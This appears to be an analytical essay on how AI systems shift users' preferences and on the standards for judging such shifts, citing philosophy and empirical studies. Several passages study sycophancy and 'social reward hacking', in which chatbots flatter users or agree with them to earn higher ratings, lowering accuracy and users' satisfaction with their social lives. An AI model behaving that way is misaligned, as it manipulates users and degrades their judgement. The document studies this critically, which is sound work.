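| Bob before the change | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
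| Bob after the change | 100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time comes close to using Bob's judgement at each moment. Ordinary preference training of language models is closer to using his judgement afterwards, because raters compare answers after reading them.

One reason to judge a change by what people think of it afterwards is that they know more about it once they have lived with it. But by this standard, any change that makes people like the result counts as an improvement, even if it does so through manipulation.

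Using the earlier judgement seems to remove the reward for manipulating people, but it can trap them in their old views. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, a system that serves his current values will keep him believing. Using the earlier judgement can even make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant helps him become one, and he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted it.

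Some changes are hard to judge both before and after they happen. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person who could become a vampire. She can't know beforehand what it is like, and becoming one would change what she cares about. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes making such choices using a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. If only the earlier and later Bob are included, the conspiracy theories count as an improvement once the later Bob has more than half the weight, but no experiment can determine what that weight should be.

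Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as with no system. The rule allows no influence in Bob's case because his earlier and later selves disagree. Each of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues compare either permits undesirable influence or can be too restrictive to be useful.

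They add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. If the system encouraged a man who fears water to take swimming lessons, most people would probably side with his later self. They would judge the two stories differently because of a view about what is good for the person, which satisfaction scores don't measure.

### Wants that adapt to circumstances

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants count, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

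The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples with higher stakes in *Women and Human Development*. In a 1944 survey near Calcutta, 45.6% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had not complained about their lack of clean water until a government programme raised their awareness. Afterwards they were much more discontented with their circumstances, even though their lives were getting better, and they demanded clean water and a health visitor. They were also pleased with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back.

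Nussbaum thinks some adaptation is good. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people are better off giving up such hopes. She argues that to explain why accepting dirty water is different, Elster needs an account of which goods everyone has a right to. Experts could use such an account to overrule what people say about their own lives, so Nussbaum would give people's wishes some weight and aim to provide real opportunities, which people can choose not to use.

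### Endorsement on informed reflection

Another way to avoid overruling people is to ask what they would want if they knew more. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whose theory Nussbaum examines, called a desire rational if it would survive repeated reflection on the facts, without the influence of authority, reward, punishment or value-laden language. This standard can rule out a wish based on a false belief without replacing a person's values with someone else's.

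Nussbaum objects that Brandt's procedure isn't as value-free as he claimed. One of Brandt's examples is a wealthy man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save money. Calling the man's thrift exaggerated requires a view about how much thrift is reasonable.

Reflection can also reinforce the influence it should correct. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. If she reflects, she may side with her wish to obey, which is the part of her thinking that her upbringing distorted.

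Colburn asks whether an influence works only if the person doesn't know about it. Aesop's fox couldn't keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. But someone who deliberately learns to enjoy what she can have knows why her tastes are changing. By this test, asking a chatbot for help to enjoy running is harmless, but losing patience with friends after weeks of a chatbot's effortless agreement may not be.

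In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) similarly want systems to help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would reject if they knew about them. But knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it. Warnings failed to reduce the effect of biased autocomplete, for example, and the fact that the effect persisted doesn't make it an improvement.

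### Variety and the ability to correct mistakes

Even if every user endorses a change, the group may become worse at finding its mistakes. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an unpopular opinion does harm whether or not it is true. If the opinion is true, the group stays wrong, and if it is partly true, the group misses that part. If it is false, people who never hear it can forget why their own view is right, and may then struggle to defend that view or revise it when the facts change.

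In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group of varied problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to get stuck in the same places, where someone who thinks differently can still make progress.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that these conditions all but guarantee the result. They assume that whenever a solver is stuck on an answer that isn't the best, someone else in the pool can improve on it. The group of "best" solvers also consists of copies of a single solver. The theorem therefore doesn't show that variety usually matters more than ability. People have to differ in useful ways, and it doesn't help if each of them gives a different wrong dose for a medicine.

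In Kevin Zollman's simulations, groups of scientists can agree too early. The scientists choose between two methods and learn from their own results and their colleagues'. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can make the whole group abandon the better method, and then nobody tests it again. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often ended up with the better method. In later simulations, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found this advantage mainly on hard problems, such as when the two methods are almost equally good.

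A group therefore doesn't need permanent disagreement, but some of its members should keep testing alternatives until the evidence is strong. Acemoglu and colleagues worry that rapid retraining reduces the amount of independent information in the system's data. Even a slight shared influence can remove most of the benefit of asking a large crowd, because it makes people's errors correlated. By a standard formula, the average of *n* people's estimates is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people, if their errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. For 1,000 people, this is about 91 if *r* is 0.01 and about 10 if *r* is 0.1.

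### A fair share of influence

A system can also change how much each person's knowledge counts. In the averaging model, the group's final belief is a weighted average of what its members first observed, and each person's influence is their weight in that average. In the earlier example of a segregated majority and minority, each majority member has 1.4 times the influence of a minority member even without AI. An AI aggregator can widen or narrow that difference. Acemoglu and colleagues treat this as a kind of unfairness that standard tests miss, because those tests look for unequal prediction errors between groups.

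This matters for two reasons. People whose knowledge barely counts can't correct the group's mistakes. And when a group decides what to value or how to live, all its members have a claim to be heard, whether or not including them makes the result more accurate.

On factual questions, however, equal influence can make a group less accurate. Suppose two laypeople each estimate a quantity with an error variance of 1, and an expert estimates it with a variance of 0.25. A simple average of all three has a variance of 0.25, no better than the expert alone. Giving the expert two thirds of the weight and each layperson a sixth reduces it to about 0.17. Differences in knowledge can justify unequal influence, but someone has to identify the people who know more.

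### What counts as a better system

A developer might say a system has improved because users rate it higher, because it scores better on an independent test, or because it agrees with its users more. Sycophancy alone can raise both ratings and agreement.

Suppose users answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 62 questions, because both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. If users approve of 80% of the answers that match their own and 50% of the rest, they approve of about 69 answers. The developer then trains the system until it always gives the user's answer. Approval rises to 80 and agreement to 100, but the system's correct answers fall from 80 to 70.

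More agreement can also be a good sign. If the users and the system each learned to answer 95% of the questions correctly, and their mistakes stayed independent, they would agree on about 90% of them. Sycophancy can also raise agreement, so telling the two apart requires an independent test.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases in which an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as high ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of users' long-term well-being. In a close relationship, they argue, a system can influence both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it. This can happen without the user or the developer intending it. When the user later rates the system, the rating partly reflects how the system has changed the user.

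An independent test doesn't have this weakness, but it can fail to measure what users want. For example, someone who wants company gains little from a chatbot that is better at geography. Kirk and colleagues suggest judging relationships with AI by three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. These cover more than a test score does and are harder to satisfy with flattery, although a flattered user may still feel competent.

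### One trial judged by every standard

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot made people feel understood but less satisfied with their social lives. Different criteria for improvement lead to very different judgments of this result. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Standard | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The published outcomes don't show whether people judged their situations correctly | Unknown |
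| People's judgement before the change | In a separate study, people wanted emotional support much more from those close to them than from AI | Probably worse |
| People's judgement after the change | Conversations felt more helpful, but social life was less satisfying | Mixed |
| Informed reflection | Nobody told participants about the effects and asked whether they accepted them | Unknown |
| Variety and correction | No measure of variety; no detectable change in humility or time with others | No loss detected |
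| Distribution of influence | The AI gained ground on friends and family as a source of advice | Probably worse |
| User ratings of the system | Higher for understanding and helpfulness | Better |

Participants felt better after their conversations and were more inclined to act on the chatbot's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the neutral or challenging chatbot's, though that doesn't prove the advice was wrong. A developer who looked only at ratings would miss this difference and call the result a success.

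The conclusion about influence assumes that many people would make the same shift. One person asking a chatbot instead of a friend changes little, but if millions did, a few models would replace many different advisers. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards the AI, while increased certainty did not explain it. People seem to have moved towards the AI because of how it made them feel rather than because it convinced them.

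The fall in social satisfaction isn't necessarily bad, since the women in Andhra Pradesh also became less satisfied as they learned to expect more. But Nussbaum also describes privileged people who get used to being pampered and are unusually discontented when it stops. The trial looks more like this second case, because there was no sign that participants' relationships had got worse. Still, people with dismissive friends may have learned that they deserved better, and an average doesn't distinguish them from people who had come to expect constant agreement.

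### How researchers could measure the standards

Accuracy is the easiest standard to measure, and researchers can do it by testing the people and the system separately. To measure the learning gap as well, they would need to record what each person knew at the start.

Before a trial, researchers could describe possible outcomes to participants, such as a chatbot that understands the user better and friends who seem less satisfying, and ask them to rate these outcomes then and again at the end. A group without a chatbot would show how much people's ratings change anyway. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had such a group, so collecting these ratings would have required only a few extra questions.

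To test for informed reflection, researchers could tell a random half of the participants how the chatbot had affected people's satisfaction, then ask everyone whether they wanted to keep using it. They could also take the chatbot away and test participants again a month later. According to Nussbaum, Elster thought that changes based on learning tend to last, while adaptive preferences tend to reverse when circumstances change. This second test isn't conclusive, because bad habits can last too, and students' ideas stayed more alike even after they had stopped using ChatGPT.

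The correlation between people's errors would show how much independent information a group still has. To test whether the group can correct itself, researchers could present strong evidence against a belief its members share and record how many change their minds. They could measure one person's influence by changing what that person knows at the start. If raising the person's first estimate by 0.1 raises the group's final belief by 0.02, the person has 20% of the influence. This measurement is practical in a laboratory, but with a commercial chatbot only the developer could trace the effect through training.

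Researchers can't tell from these measurements how large a gain in accuracy would justify a loss of satisfaction or variety, so they should choose their standard before the trial begins. If they test six unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the chatbot affects none of them, there is still a 26% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.
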